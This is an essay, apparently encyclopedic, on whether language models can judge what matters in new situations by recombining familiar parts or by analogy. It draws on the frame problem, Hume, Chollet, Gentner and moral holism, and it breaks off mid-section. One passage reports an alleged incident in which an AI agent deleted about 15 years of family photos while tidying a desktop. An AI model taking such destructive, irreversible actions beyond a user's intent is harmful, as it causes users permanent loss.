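# Can familiar parts show what matters in a new situation? Recombination, analogy and language models

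## The question: judging what matters when no past case matches

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of human writing to predict the next word of a text. Most of its information about what matters to people comes from that writing, which records past cases. Companies now let these models act on people's files, mail and money, and some of the situations that arise match no recorded case. People disagree about whether the record can still guide the models then. Some argue that it can, because a new situation breaks down into familiar parts whose importance people already know. Others argue that in some situations the new thing is which parts matter, and that no collection of past cases can settle that. The dispute is older than language models, and much of it concerns reasoning in general, by people as well as machines.

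The question centres on the relevance judgment, a decision about which features of a situation bear on what to do or believe, and how much. A reasoner can pick out the right features and still weight them wrongly. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), a test of moral competence in language models, therefore asks models first to name the morally relevant features of a story and then to weight them. In the paper's example, a passer-by who finds a person lying injured in the street sees at once that the injury matters, takes in how old or frail the person looks, and never considers the day of the week. Ignoring irrelevant features is so easy for the passer-by that the difficulty of the judgment is hidden. Someone who had to consider and dismiss the day of the week, the lighting and the person's clothes one by one would be slow to help.

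A precedent is a past case, recorded in text or in law, in which people know what mattered. A reasoner facing a new situation can often find a precedent that fits and copy its answer. Judging what matters is hard when no precedent fits.

### The frame problem

Artificial intelligence researchers ran into this difficulty early and called it the frame problem. The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained it with a story about three robots in his 1980s essay *Cognitive Wheels*.

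The first, R1, needs its spare battery, which is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, and R1 pulls the wagon out to get the battery. R1's stored facts include the bomb's position, but R1 does not infer that the bomb will come along. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. R1D1 proves that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off just as it starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. The third robot, R2D1, tags implications as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the door, adding thousands of implications to its list of those to ignore, until the bomb goes off. R2D1 has to examine each implication to discard it, so the tagging saves no time.

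Two different problems go by the name. The narrow one belongs to formal logic, and John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed it in 1969. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates it with two rules: an object has colour c after someone paints it c, and it has position p after someone moves it to p. Start with a red object in the house, paint it blue, then move it to the garden. Logic yields the conclusion that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, since neither rule excludes the possibility that moving a thing changes its colour. The obvious repair is to add "frame axioms", which state what each action leaves alone. With M actions and N properties that takes nearly M × N axioms, so a hundred actions and a thousand properties would call for almost a hundred thousand of them. Logicians later replaced the list with a default, that nothing changes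 without evidence that it does, and developed logics in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. According to the encyclopedia, the narrow problem is now more or less solved. (Language models do not run on such axioms and still slip in a similar way: *ProRAC* (2025), a method for reasoning about actions, lists forgotten and wrongly updated object states among their errors.)

The wide problem, which Hayes called "the whole pudding", is how a reasoner finds what is relevant without examining everything that is not. No such list of axioms helps here, because relevance depends on the reasoner's purpose. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. The fact that it can now fill the cup matters if it is making tea, while the bare patch of shelf matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. A designer could write down what is relevant in each context, but the robot would then have to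 recognise the context by picking out the relevant features of a still wider one. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw an infinite regress in this.

More knowledge does not obviously help either. Dennett supposes that R1D1 knows the correct probability of every effect of its action: 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon as it moves. Only the last figure matters, but R1D1 cannot tell that from the number itself. "A walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff", Dennett writes, unless its design lets it find the right bits of knowledge at the right times.

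A language model holds a great many facts, but the text it learned from also carries traces of what people paid attention to, which the robots' axioms lacked. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, compares training to working out which switch controls which ceiling light. The model is trained on words in widely varied contexts and adjusted after each wrong prediction, until words that make a difference to what follows carry weight in its calculations and other words carry almost none. Since writers dwell on what they care about and leave out most of the rest, a model that predicts their words well picks up much of their sense of what matters.

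*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 13 models summarised the same documents at lengths from 200 words down to 10, on the assumption that the shortest summary keeps what a model treats as most important. The models ranked information consistently and broadly agreed with one another, but they agreed only weakly with the ratings of 18 human experts. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and importance in a summary is narrower than importance in life, but the result is a reason not to assume that models and people agree on what matters.

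### Three premises

The idea that familiar parts might be enough also goes back to the early debates. Dennett describes making himself a midnight snack. He may never have made this exact sandwich before, but he can combine routines he already has, such as spreading mayonnaise and getting things out of the fridge. He left open whether a well-integrated set of such routines would solve the frame problem for him, at least in his more mindless moments. The AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank were more hopeful. They proposed that experience consists of variations on a manageable number of stereotyped scenes, and that a machine with a good stock of these would attend to the right things by habit.

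Dennett doubted systems of this kind because they worked well only while the world matched their stereotypes. When it didn't, they kept repeating a fixed routine, as an insect might, until a designer added the missing case. His objection about designers only partly applies to language models, which learn their stereotypes from text. How they respond when the world departs from those stereotypes is still an open question.

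The general form of this idea, the sufficiency claim, is that recombining familiar parts is enough to judge relevance in any new situation. A familiar part is an element that has occurred in past cases, such as an object, relation, rule or motive. The claim rests on three premises.

1. Every new situation has a description in familiar parts.
2. The importance of the whole follows from the importance of the parts and familiar ways of combining them.
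3. The reasoner can find the right decomposition unaided.

A decomposition is a division of a situation into parts, and one situation allows many.

The claim needs all three premises. If the first fails, the situation contains something the record doesn't cover. If the second fails, a reasoner could know every part and its proper weight and still not know what the situation requires. Dennett's robots show what happens when the third fails. The battery, wagon and bomb are all familiar, and small children know that things on a wagon move with it, which is enough to predict the disaster. But wall colours and wheel revolutions are familiar too, and none of the robots could pick out in time the few parts that mattered.

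The first two premises are also in some tension. The first is easy to make true by choosing small enough parts, since practically any event can be described in common English words. But the smaller the parts, the harder the second premise is to defend. For example, nobody can work out what a contract commits them to from how much "party", "shall" and "the" each matter on their own.

After almost any surprise, someone can describe what happened in a way that makes it look ordinary. R1's designers could have explained their first failure by saying that the bomb was on the wagon too. People explain their own mistakes in the same way, as in Dennett's example of a piano that gets stuck halfway up the stairs because of an obstacle that nobody foresaw, though anyone could have. Such a description supports only the first premise, because whoever gives it knows the outcome and can choose the parts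 that lead there. It is not evidence that someone who did not know the outcome could have inferred the importance of the whole from those parts, or that anyone would have divided the situation that way beforehand.

Tests of language models can go wrong in the same way. As Kilov and colleagues point out, a real situation allows endless descriptions, while a written dilemma reaches the model with most of the choosing done. Its author has cut the clutter, used words like "steal" or "save" that announce what is at stake, and finished with a forced choice. (Even a test built around the frame problem, by Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, gave the models ten numbered facts to sort.)

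Kilov and colleagues tried to remove that help. When the task was to name the morally relevant features of 12 published stories, human judges preferred the answers of four of the six models to those of lay people. On 12 new stories, which buried the relevant features in irrelevant detail, no model beat the lay people and three did worse. This fits the idea that finding the parts is a separate skill, but the evidence is thin. The gap was modest, as the researchers estimated that judges would still prefer the weakest model's answer to the human one in about 41 of every 100 comparisons. The researchers had also picked the best human answer for each story. Irrelevant detail wasn't the only difference between the two sets, since the models could have seen the published stories in training. Stronger models have long since replaced all six.

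### The recording on the answering machine

An invented case shows how the premises are supposed to work together. A woman's laptop is full, and she tells an AI assistant with access to her files to free up space by deleting old things she no longer uses. The old files include installers, duplicate downloads and a forty-second audio file from 2009, which takes up less than a megabyte and which nobody has opened in eleven years. It is an answering machine message from her mother, who says she's running late and to start dinner without her. The laptop also holds the order of service for her mother's funeral. In this example, nothing in the model's training text describes an assistant in this position.

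One familiar part is routine deletion. Considered alone, it is a reason to delete the file, which is old, unused and within the letter of the instruction, and whose message went out of date the same evening. But the file is also a keepsake, and people keep those because of whom they come from, so usefulness is the wrong test. Another part is grief. The speaker is dead and will leave no more messages, which makes losing this one more serious. Bereaved people may also leave a thing untouched for a long time and still want it badly, so the eleven years don't show that the file is unwanted. The last part is irreversibility. If this is the only copy, deletion is final, and anyone who has worked with computers knows to check before taking a step they can't undo.

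The ways of combining these parts are familiar as well, and no step requires a matching case. A request covers what the person had in mind, and people who ask for more space generally have junk in mind, so the recording probably falls outside the request. Deleting it risks a large and permanent loss to free less than a megabyte, while asking the user takes her a few seconds. So the assistant should clear the rest, leave the recording alone and tell her that it is there.

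But the example as told assumes the third premise. In practice, an assistant starts with a file name, a size, a date and a format. Those are familiar parts too, and they would lead it to delete the file. The assistant has to recognize that the file might be a keepsake without anyone mentioning keepsakes.

The parts themselves are on record. *Who Acts When the User Is Gone?* (Khadka, Goswami and Das, 2026) analysed 800 Reddit posts about the accounts and devices of people who had died or were planning for their death. Some posters wanted to preserve photos, messages or voice recordings, and the loss of data was the main risk in 393 of the posts, or 49.1%. The sample cannot show how common such wishes are, but it shows that people write about them in public, where a model can learn from them.

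A real case closely resembles the invented one. PRI (2015) reported on Stan Beaton, a widower in northern England whose only record of his wife's voice was her greeting on their answering service. His phone company erased it during an upgrade, and engineers worked for three days to recover it. Unlike in the invented case, Beaton hadn't asked anyone to delete anything, and nobody had considered what the greeting was worth.

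An assistant that deletes keepsakes is also a realistic case. In an AI Incident Database entry from February 2026, the investor Nick Davidov alleged that Anthropic's Claude Cowork deleted about 15 years of family photos after he asked it to organise his wife's desktop. He later got them back through a recovery feature. According to the agent's account, quoted by Futurism, its script had removed what it took for a separate, empty folder. An agent that fully understood what family photos mean to people could have made the same mistake about what the folder held.

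In composition, the assistant combines the parts of the situation using familiar rules. Beaton's story suggests it could also reach the same judgment by analogy, mapping a known case (the source) onto the new one (the target) and applying the same conclusion. The loss of the greeting shocked Beaton, so the loss of this recording would probably hurt the user. Analogy can work from a single good source, but the assistant has to recall that source first. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that analogy depends on information from fields that had previously seemed irrelevant.

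## The case that familiar parts are enough

Supporters of the sufficiency claim can draw on David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume held that imagination is less free than it seems. Even when people picture monsters or travel in thought to the far end of the universe, he argued, they only rearrange material that experience has supplied. Someone who thinks of a golden mountain joins two ideas they already had, gold and mountain. Someone who thinks of a virtuous horse takes virtue from their own feelings and adds it to the shape of an animal they know. Hume listed four operations, "compounding, transposing, augmenting, or diminishing", and thought they accounted for everything the mind creates.

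Hume gave two arguments. The first was that when people analyse a complicated idea, they always find simple ones that copy some earlier sensation or feeling. Even the idea of God, he thought, comes from taking the goodness and wisdom people find in their own minds and increasing them without limit. The second was that people who lack a sense also lack the ideas that come from it. A blind person, he said, has no idea of colour, but would gain one if someone restored their sight.

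Hume's argument from missing senses implies that a model trained only on text lacks the idea of wine, because it has never tasted any, even if its training data included many descriptions of wine. Anyone who wants to apply Hume to language models has to drop that part of his account and hold that written accounts of a thing, and of how people treat it, are enough to judge how much it matters. This is fairly plausible for relevance judgments, as with the recording on the laptop.

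### Systematicity

Thinking of a golden mountain takes only two ideas side by side, but most thoughts have more structure. "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" contain the same parts but differ in who loves whom. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn built an argument on such pairs in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), pointing out that nobody understands one of those sentences and not the other. They called this systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others.

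To show that language might have been different, Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined someone learning English from an enormous phrase book. The learner could memorise the entry for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry is a separate fact. Vocabulary does work this way, since a person can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". But no native speaker knows sentences that way. The best explanation is that speakers build sentences from parts that fill roles, so anyone who can build one of the sentences about the cats can build the other.

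Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought works in the same way, so anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They were prepared to bet that this holds for most animals too, so that an animal that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

If they are right, a mind that can think about familiar parts needs nothing more to think about a great many unfamiliar situations. But systematicity concerns what a thinker can represent, and representing a situation is not the same as judging it. A thinker could represent both John loving the girl and the girl loving John without recognizing that the two may matter very differently to John.

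They also relied on what they called the principle of compositionality, that a word makes approximately the same contribution to the meaning of every sentence in which it occurs. This comes closer to the second premise of the sufficiency claim. The word "approximately" is needed because "John went to the store and Mary went to the store" implies that Mary went to the store, but "the flag is red, white and blue" doesn't imply that the flag is blue, as Fodor and Pylyshyn admit in a footnote. A conclusion about importance would need a separate principle, that a part carries about the same weight wherever it occurs, and their argument doesn't supply one.

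Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that minds recombine parts while making a case against neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models. They claimed that a network that only learns which things tend to go together need not be systematic, unless its designers use it to imitate a machine that works on structured symbols. A chapter in *The Architecture of Cognition*, written about 25 years later, argues that human thought is less systematic than they claimed, but that network theories had not yet explained how systematic it is. Experiments on composition have since examined this question in language models.

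### The kaleidoscope hypothesis

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, makes perhaps the most direct modern statement of the claim. In *The future of AI*, a chapter of his 2025 textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he writes that intelligence works because "nothing is ever truly without precedent". He reasons that no mind, however clever, could cope with a future that had nothing in common with the past, yet people do cope with new things. A person from the 17th century who saw a jet plane might call it a large, loud metal bird that doesn't flap its wings. Shoppers find their way around a new supermarket by relating it to other stores.

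Chollet calls the general idea the kaleidoscope hypothesis. A kaleidoscope makes endless patterns out of a few glass beads and some mirrors. He suggests that the world likewise looks endlessly new but consists of combinations of a fairly small number of "atoms of meaning". He thinks similarities between things exist in nature as well as in people's heads. Electromagnetism is analogous to gravity, for instance, and animals resemble one another in structure because they share ancestors.

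On this view, intelligence has two components. Abstraction acquisition is extracting reusable patterns from experience, and on-the-fly recombination is selecting some of those patterns and combining them into a model of the current situation. Both have to be efficient. Chollet does not consider someone very intelligent if they must go through every possible move on a chessboard to find the best one.

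Requiring efficiency adds something like the third premise, that the reasoner can find the right decomposition unaided, which Dennett's robots could not do. But Chollet includes efficient selection in his definition of intelligence, and the hypothesis is only that the parts exist. A particular reasoner may still fail to pick the right ones in time.

Chollet long doubted that language models could do this. In *It's Not About Scale, It's About Abstraction*, a keynote released in October 2024, he argued that their success depends on how familiar a task is and not at all on how complex it is. For example, he said that in the months after its release, ChatGPT would answer that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the well-known trick question uses one kilo of each. In the textbook he writes that classic models acquire abstractions during training but have "zero ability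 to recombine what they know at test time".

Chollet makes an exception for newer systems. In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI tested it on ARC-AGI, Chollet's collection of grid puzzles. Each puzzle follows its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples. o3 scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at over $20,000 per puzzle, while models without such reasoning had reached about 10%. Chollet saw the first signs of genuine "fluid intelligence" in o3. He described its chain of reasoning as a product of recombining knowledge, in remarks quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog.

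o3 did badly on a harder version of the puzzles in 2025, but newer models have since overtaken those verdicts, and the kaleidoscope hypothesis never depended on them. His change of mind is still informative. By his own account, the ability that language models lacked was one they could begin to gain once developers let them search for an answer while working on the problem.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity, all of which the hypothesis has to cover. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, and Hume's golden mountain is a simple example. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an established style or set of rules, such as a new sonata in a known form. Transformational creativity changes the rules, allowing ideas that the old ones excluded. One of her examples is the chemist August Kekulé's proposal that the benzene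 molecule is a ring, made when chemists thought of carbon compounds as open strings of atoms. Boden calls an idea merely novel, rather than truly original, if the rules behind familiar ideas could also have produced it.

The sufficiency claim easily accounts for new combinations and new moves under old rules. Changes to the rules are harder to explain, but supporters can reply that changing a rule is also a familiar thing to do. Everyone has seen a string tied into a loop, and Kekulé later recalled a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. On this view, the benzene ring combined a molecule with a closed loop. The reply has some force, but it interprets "familiar ways of combining" very broadly. If every change of rules counts as another combination, no creative act could count against the claim, and the claim gives less guidance about any particular new case.

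### Counting the combinations

A separate argument uses arithmetic to rule out a rival explanation of competence, that the reasoner has simply stored the answers. Suppose someone has 1,000 separate skills, and each task calls for five of them. The number of different sets of five is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 8,250,291,250,200,

or about 8.25 trillion. (The division by 120 is there because the order of the five skills doesn't matter.) If a recorded example took only 100 words, one example of each combination would fill about 825 trillion words. The largest training sets whose size developers had disclosed by 2025 ran to tens of trillions of words or fragments of words, and much of that text goes over the same common combinations. A reasoner that does well on combinations drawn at random must therefore be working most of them out from something smaller than whole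 cases. Arora and Goyal's theory of how language models gain skills rests on similar reasoning.

Ordinary language is a real example. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, the psychologist George Miller once estimated that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe, roughly 400 million billion. People understand new ones all the time, and they can't be looking them up.

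The arithmetic shows what success on random combinations would prove, but finding out whether a given model succeeds takes tests. Drawing the combinations at random matters because the situations people write about are concentrated in a small part of the 8.25 trillion possible combinations. A model could have memorised much of that part, and would then look more capable than it is on a test drawn from it.

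Supporters can argue for the second premise by applying the same count to considerations that bear on a decision, such as grief, privacy or haste. If the importance of each combination were unrelated to the importance of its parts, nobody could learn more than a tiny fraction of the combinations. Yet people make tolerable judgments about most of the new combinations they meet. So importance must, for the most part, follow from the parts and from ways of combining them that people can learn. This is about the strongest argument for the second premise, but its conclusion holds only for the most part, while the premise is meant to hold in any new situation.

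The number of possible combinations also falls quickly for smaller groups. A thousand considerations make only 499,500 pairs, and a large corpus could contain most of them. Any set of five contains ten pairs, so a reasoner could handle a new set by combining what it knows about each pair. A pharmacist does this when checking five medicines against a list of two-drug interactions. The method is safe as long as nothing important depends on three or more of the medicines at once.

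### How an analogy carries a judgment across

Analogy instead carries over a whole arrangement of parts from a past situation at once. In Metacast's transcript of his 2024 talk, Chollet equates intelligence with sensitivity to analogies. The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed, step by step, how analogy might work in her structure-mapping theory.

In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) divides what a person knows about a situation into objects, attributes and relations. An attribute belongs to a single object, as when the sun is yellow. A relation links two or more objects, as when a planet revolves around the sun. A higher-order relation links whole statements, as when the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve.

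Her main example compares the hydrogen atom to the solar system. A person who hears it pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet. They drop attributes such as the sun's yellow color. Then they try to carry the relations across, and conclude that the electron revolves around the nucleus.

Some relations should stay behind, though. The sun is more massive than the planet and also hotter. The two statements have the same form, yet people carry over the mass and ignore the temperature. Gentner's explanation is that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. (She calls this the systematicity principle, which is a different idea from Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity.) In the solar system the force of attraction is

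F = G × (mass of sun) × (mass of planet) ÷ R²,

where R is the distance between the two bodies and G is a constant. The same force equals each body's mass times its acceleration, so the lighter body accelerates more and circles the heavier one. If the planet were the more massive of the two, the sun would revolve around it. Distance, force, mass and revolution all constrain one another, while temperature appears nowhere in the equations. The atom has equations of the same shape, with electric charges in place of the masses in the formula for the force. People don't need to know any of this exactly, Gentner adds, since a rough sense that force, mass and motion hang together is often enough.

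The mapping can also produce new claims about the target. If a statement belongs to the shared system in the source but is missing from the target, the person adds it to the target as a candidate inference. Someone who knows only that the electron revolves might infer that the nucleus's attraction causes this. Similarly, someone told that heat is like water might know that a vessel can have a lid and that a punctured vessel leaks. The theory favours carrying over the leak, because it involves a cause, so the candidate inference is that a hole in a house's wall lets heat out.

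A candidate inference is still a guess, and Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, gives three criteria for checking it. The mapping has to be structurally consistent, with each object paired with only one other. The inference mustn't contradict what the reasoner already knows about the target. And if the reasoner has a goal, the inference should be relevant to it. The atom shows why these checks matter. In classical physics, an orbiting electron would radiate away its energy and spiral into the nucleus, so physicists had to give up the picture of electrons as tiny planets.

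The same steps apply to the recording on the laptop, with Stan Beaton's lost greeting as the source. Beaton corresponds to the user, his wife to her mother, the greeting to the audio file and the phone company's upgrade to the clean-up. The assistant drops attributes, such as Beaton being English. It keeps the connected relations, in which a recording preserves a loved one's voice and erasing it distresses the listener. The candidate inference is that deleting the file would distress the user. Before relying on this inference, the assistant should look for facts that would undermine it, such as a second copy in a backup.

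This theory lends support to the sufficiency claim because its rules depend only on the form of the knowledge. They select mass over temperature without anyone having marked mass as important. Gentner intended this, arguing that if people kept only the inferences that already seemed appropriate, they could never learn anything new from an analogy. People decide whether to accept the result in a separate, later step.

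The reasoner also has to think of a source, and people are often bad at that. Gentner describes a 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino, who asked people to come up with a persuasive analogy for a scenario that paralleled a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% used the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it didn't. So people can have a suitable precedent in memory and still not use it. This is less of a problem in ordinary life, because things that look alike often work alike, and experts get better at seeing past the surface in their own field.

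### Analogy as the core of thought

In *Surfaces and Essences* (2013), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the psychologist Emmanuel Sander go much further than Gentner. They argue that every concept grows out of a long series of mostly unconscious analogies, and that people recognise anything at all by matching it to what they have met before. In one of their examples, a school principal has just confiscated an eight-year-old boy's bicycle, and the boy's parent searches memory for a meaningfully similar experience. Hofstadter and Sander call this search an art and say it seldom has a single right answer.

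An essay by Hofstadter in *Presidential Lectures* uses the word "shadow" to show how a concept can stretch to new cases. A shadow is a dark patch where an object blocks the light. The dry land east of the Cascade mountains lies in a "rain shadow". Hofstadter adds the green circle under a tree after a snowfall, and the shortage of births that lasts for decades after a war. In each case, an obstacle blocks a flow, so less arrives on the far side. Someone who sees the missing births as a shadow already knows roughly what to ask: what the obstacle was, how much it blocked and how far the gap extends.

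The first two premises are in tension because small parts fit everything but carry little importance of their own. The same essay suggests a way to ease this tension. Hofstadter describes how people assemble small concepts into larger ones throughout their lives, a process he calls chunking. Experienced chess players see a board as a few groups of pieces with a strategic meaning, while beginners see only the individual pieces. Proverbs serve a similar purpose in daily life. A manager who thinks "when the cat's away the mice will play" has recognised a whole arrangement of people and motives, and knows what to watch for. Parts of this size have importance of their own, but they fit fewer situations exactly, so the reasoner has to judge whether the fit is close enough.

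Hofstadter sees hardly any difference between a precedent and a familiar part. His research group at Indiana University, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, counts the memory of one event as a concept, just like the blend of a hundred similar memories. Every past case then adds a reusable part, which makes the claim that familiar parts are enough easier to believe but harder to test. If all recognition is analogy, every success with a new situation supports the view, and a supporter can attribute every failure to a missed analogy. Hofstadter acknowledges that the view may be overambitious and somewhat wrong.

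### The challenge to name an exception

Supporters of the sufficiency claim can also put the burden of proof on their critics by asking them to name a situation that nobody can describe in known terms. Hume issued the original version of this challenge. He wrote that anyone who believed some idea had no source in experience could refute him "by producing that idea", and that he would then have to find the experience it came from. This division of labour is reasonable, since nobody can check every idea in advance and one good counterexample would refute the claim.

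Hume himself raised a possible counterexample, in which a man has seen every shade of blue except one. When he sees the others laid out from deepest to lightest, he notices a gap. Hume thought the man could picture the missing shade without ever having seen it, but considered the case too unusual to change his general rule. A supporter of the sufficiency claim can also accept the case, because "the shade between these two" describes the missing shade in familiar terms.

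Critics' failure to name an exception is weak evidence that familiar parts are enough. A critic has to describe the exception in words, and words are familiar parts, so the supporter can count any description as one more situation that familiar parts can describe. Hardly any critic could succeed on those terms.

Even a fair win would support only the first premise. The third is untouched because, as with explanations after a surprise, whoever gives the description has already chosen what to mention. (A test such as ARC-AGI-3, which doesn't tell the solver what the goal is, comes closer to that premise.)

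The second premise is also untouched, as Hume's own book shows. He imagines Adam with perfect powers of reasoning and no experience. Adam can see that water is fluid and transparent, but he can't infer from this that it would suffocate him. Hume also says that someone who knew no physics would never guess that two smooth slabs of marble, once together, are hard to pull straight apart but easy to slide. Smoothness and transparency are familiar qualities, and they describe the marble and the water accurately, but they don't reveal what either will do. The 17th-century observer's metal bird has the same defect, since knowing about birds wouldn't warn anyone to keep clear of the air behind a jet engine.

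A supporter can answer that people have already learned about drowning and written about it, so the danger of water is now a familiar part too. That is a good answer for water, but it works for a combination nobody has encountered only if the known effects of the parts show what they will do together.

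## The objection that a part's importance depends on the whole

In the invented case, the fact that nobody has opened a file on the laptop for eleven years is a good reason to delete an old installer but no reason to delete the mother's recording. The recording's age, if anything, counts towards keeping it. A list that gave "old" and "unopened" one fixed weight each would give the wrong answer for one of the two files. Some critics of the sufficiency claim think the weight of any reason can change like this from case to case. If they are right, the second premise is doubtful, because weights learned from past cases may not hold in a new one.

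### Reasons that change direction

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of holism about reasons, the view that a feature which counts in favour in one case may count for nothing, or against, in another. In one of his examples, the fact that a thing looks red is normally a reason to think it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to think the thing is blue. In *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness*, Tsu explains Dancy's view with a moral example. The fact that a statement is a lie is usually a reason not to make it, but in a game of bluff it may be a reason to make it.

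Holists distinguish several ways that context can affect a reason. Suppose someone thinks of a funny remark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes an appreciative audience as an "enabler", because without one the humour is no reason to speak. Offensiveness may be a defeater, which cancels the reason, and a gloomy mood that needs breaking intensifies it. Making the remark funnier might tip the balance if the offence only outweighed the humour, but not if the offence cancelled the humour as a reason to speak.

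The philosopher Roger Crisp replies that the reasons in examples like these are not basic. Humour matters because people enjoy it, so when nobody will enjoy a remark, the basic reason is absent rather than reversed. Similarly, a file's age is only a clue to whether its owner wants it. Supporters of this reply point to harms that seem to count the same way in every situation, such as an animal's suffering. If they are right, a reasoner needs to know the weights of a fairly short list of basic reasons and can work out the rest from the facts.

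This would rescue much of the second premise, but basic reasons that never vary are hard to find. Enjoyment doesn't seem to be one, since many people think a bully's enjoyment of his victim's pain doesn't count in favour of the bullying. One repair is to write the exception into the reason, so that only enjoyment without malice counts. Crisp and others have proposed a general version, in which the enablers and defeaters all belong to one larger "whole" reason. But reasons this large may seldom recur, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and something that has occurred only once is hardly a familiar part. Garrett Cullity takes the middle position that some considerations change direction and others never do, in Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002).

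Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge allow that reasons may vary from case to case but deny that this makes them unpredictable. If goodness is pleasure without malice, then pleasure counts in some cases and not in others, and one short principle covers them all. They also argue that people can judge well in new circumstances only if there is a pattern to find, in which a finite number of considerations act as reasons and a finite number of enablers and defeaters affect them in regular ways. Some of their opponents think this overrates how well people judge, and one describes moral wisdom as a skill that can fail in utterly novel circumstances. Past cases may also not reveal the whole of a finite pattern. A reasoner who has met every defeater but one will misjudge the first case in which the missing one occurs.

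Richard Holton suggests that moral principles contain a hidden clause: if an act is a lie, *and that's it*, the act is wrong. The clause means that no other principle overrides this one, given the facts. A principle can therefore be true and still seem to have exceptions. But to apply it, a reasoner has to know that nothing else in the situation matters, which is the wide frame problem again.

In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), the philosopher Shelly Kagan found a related mistake in testing whether a feature matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. In James Rachels's famous pair, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Another man, who planned to do the same, sees his cousin slip and lets him drown. The two seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kagan objected that this conclusion follows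 only if a feature adds the same amount wherever it occurs.

Suppose instead that features multiply, and that killing has a weight of 2 and letting die a weight of 1. If the other features multiply to 10, the totals are 20 and 10, but if they multiply to 0, both totals are 0 and the comparison shows no difference between killing and letting die. Self-defence may be a real example, since killing an attacker seems no worse than letting him die, even to people who think killing is usually worse.

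Kagan's argument is a reason not to judge a part's importance from a single pair of cases. But it does not refute the second premise, because multiplication is also a familiar way of combining things. Anyone who knows the rule and the factors can work out a product they have never seen.

### Two harmless cleaners

The second premise fails when a combination has an effect that no known rule supplies. A short formula makes this exact. Take a situation with two features, and let x₁ equal 1 if the first is present and 0 if it is absent, and x₂ likewise for the second. Then

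importance = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂

can represent any way in which importance depends on the two features. Here b₀ is the starting level, and b₁ and b₂ are the main effects, or what each feature contributes alone. The last number, b₁₂, is the interaction, an effect of parts together that is not the sum of their effects apart. Since x₁x₂ equals 1 only when both features are present, nobody can observe an interaction until they occur together.

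Household bleach and an ammonia-based window cleaner are safe enough when used separately with ordinary care, but they give off toxic gas when mixed. Someone who scores the danger of using neither, only the bleach, and only the window cleaner gets 0 each time. Those three scores fix b₀, b₁ and b₂ at zero but put no limit on b₁₂, so a score of 0 for using both fits them as well as a score of 100. An additive rule leaves out the interaction and predicts 0. Many more tests of bleach alone would only make the person more confident in that prediction.

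The number of possible interactions grows very fast with the number of features. With 20 features there are 20 main effects, 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Counting groups of every size, there are 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 possible terms besides b₀. If any of them might be large, the only safe way to learn them all is to see every combination of features.

Known parts are enough under either of two conditions. The first is that there are few interactions. If 20 features interact only in pairs, someone who has seen the case with no features, each feature alone and each pair has seen 211 cases and can calculate the other 1,048,365. The pharmacist who checks five medicines two at a time relies on this assumption. But the 211 cases can't show that larger groups have no additional effect, so the reasoner needs another reason to believe this.

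The other condition is that the reasoner has already seen interactions of the same kinds. A chemist who picks up two unfamiliar brands reads the labels, finds sodium hypochlorite on one and ammonia on the other, and keeps them apart. The mixture isn't new to the chemist, even if nobody has ever mixed those two brands. Whether an interaction is new therefore depends on how the reasoner divides the situation into parts. The chemist recognizes this one by looking at ingredients rather than brand names. This supports the second premise but weakens the third, since somebody has to think of reading the labels.

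### Models that can only add

Nobody who knew about cleaners would use an additive rule for them, but some learning systems can't use any other kind. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) proved this in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* for a class of kernel models, which are simple enough to analyse exactly and approximate some neural networks. A kernel model makes a prediction for a new case based on its similarity to the cases it trained on, and training never changes how it measures similarity. Lippl and Stachenfeld used a measure that ought to favour recombination, in which similarity depends only on how many components two cases share. A red circle is therefore closer to a blue circle than to a blue square.

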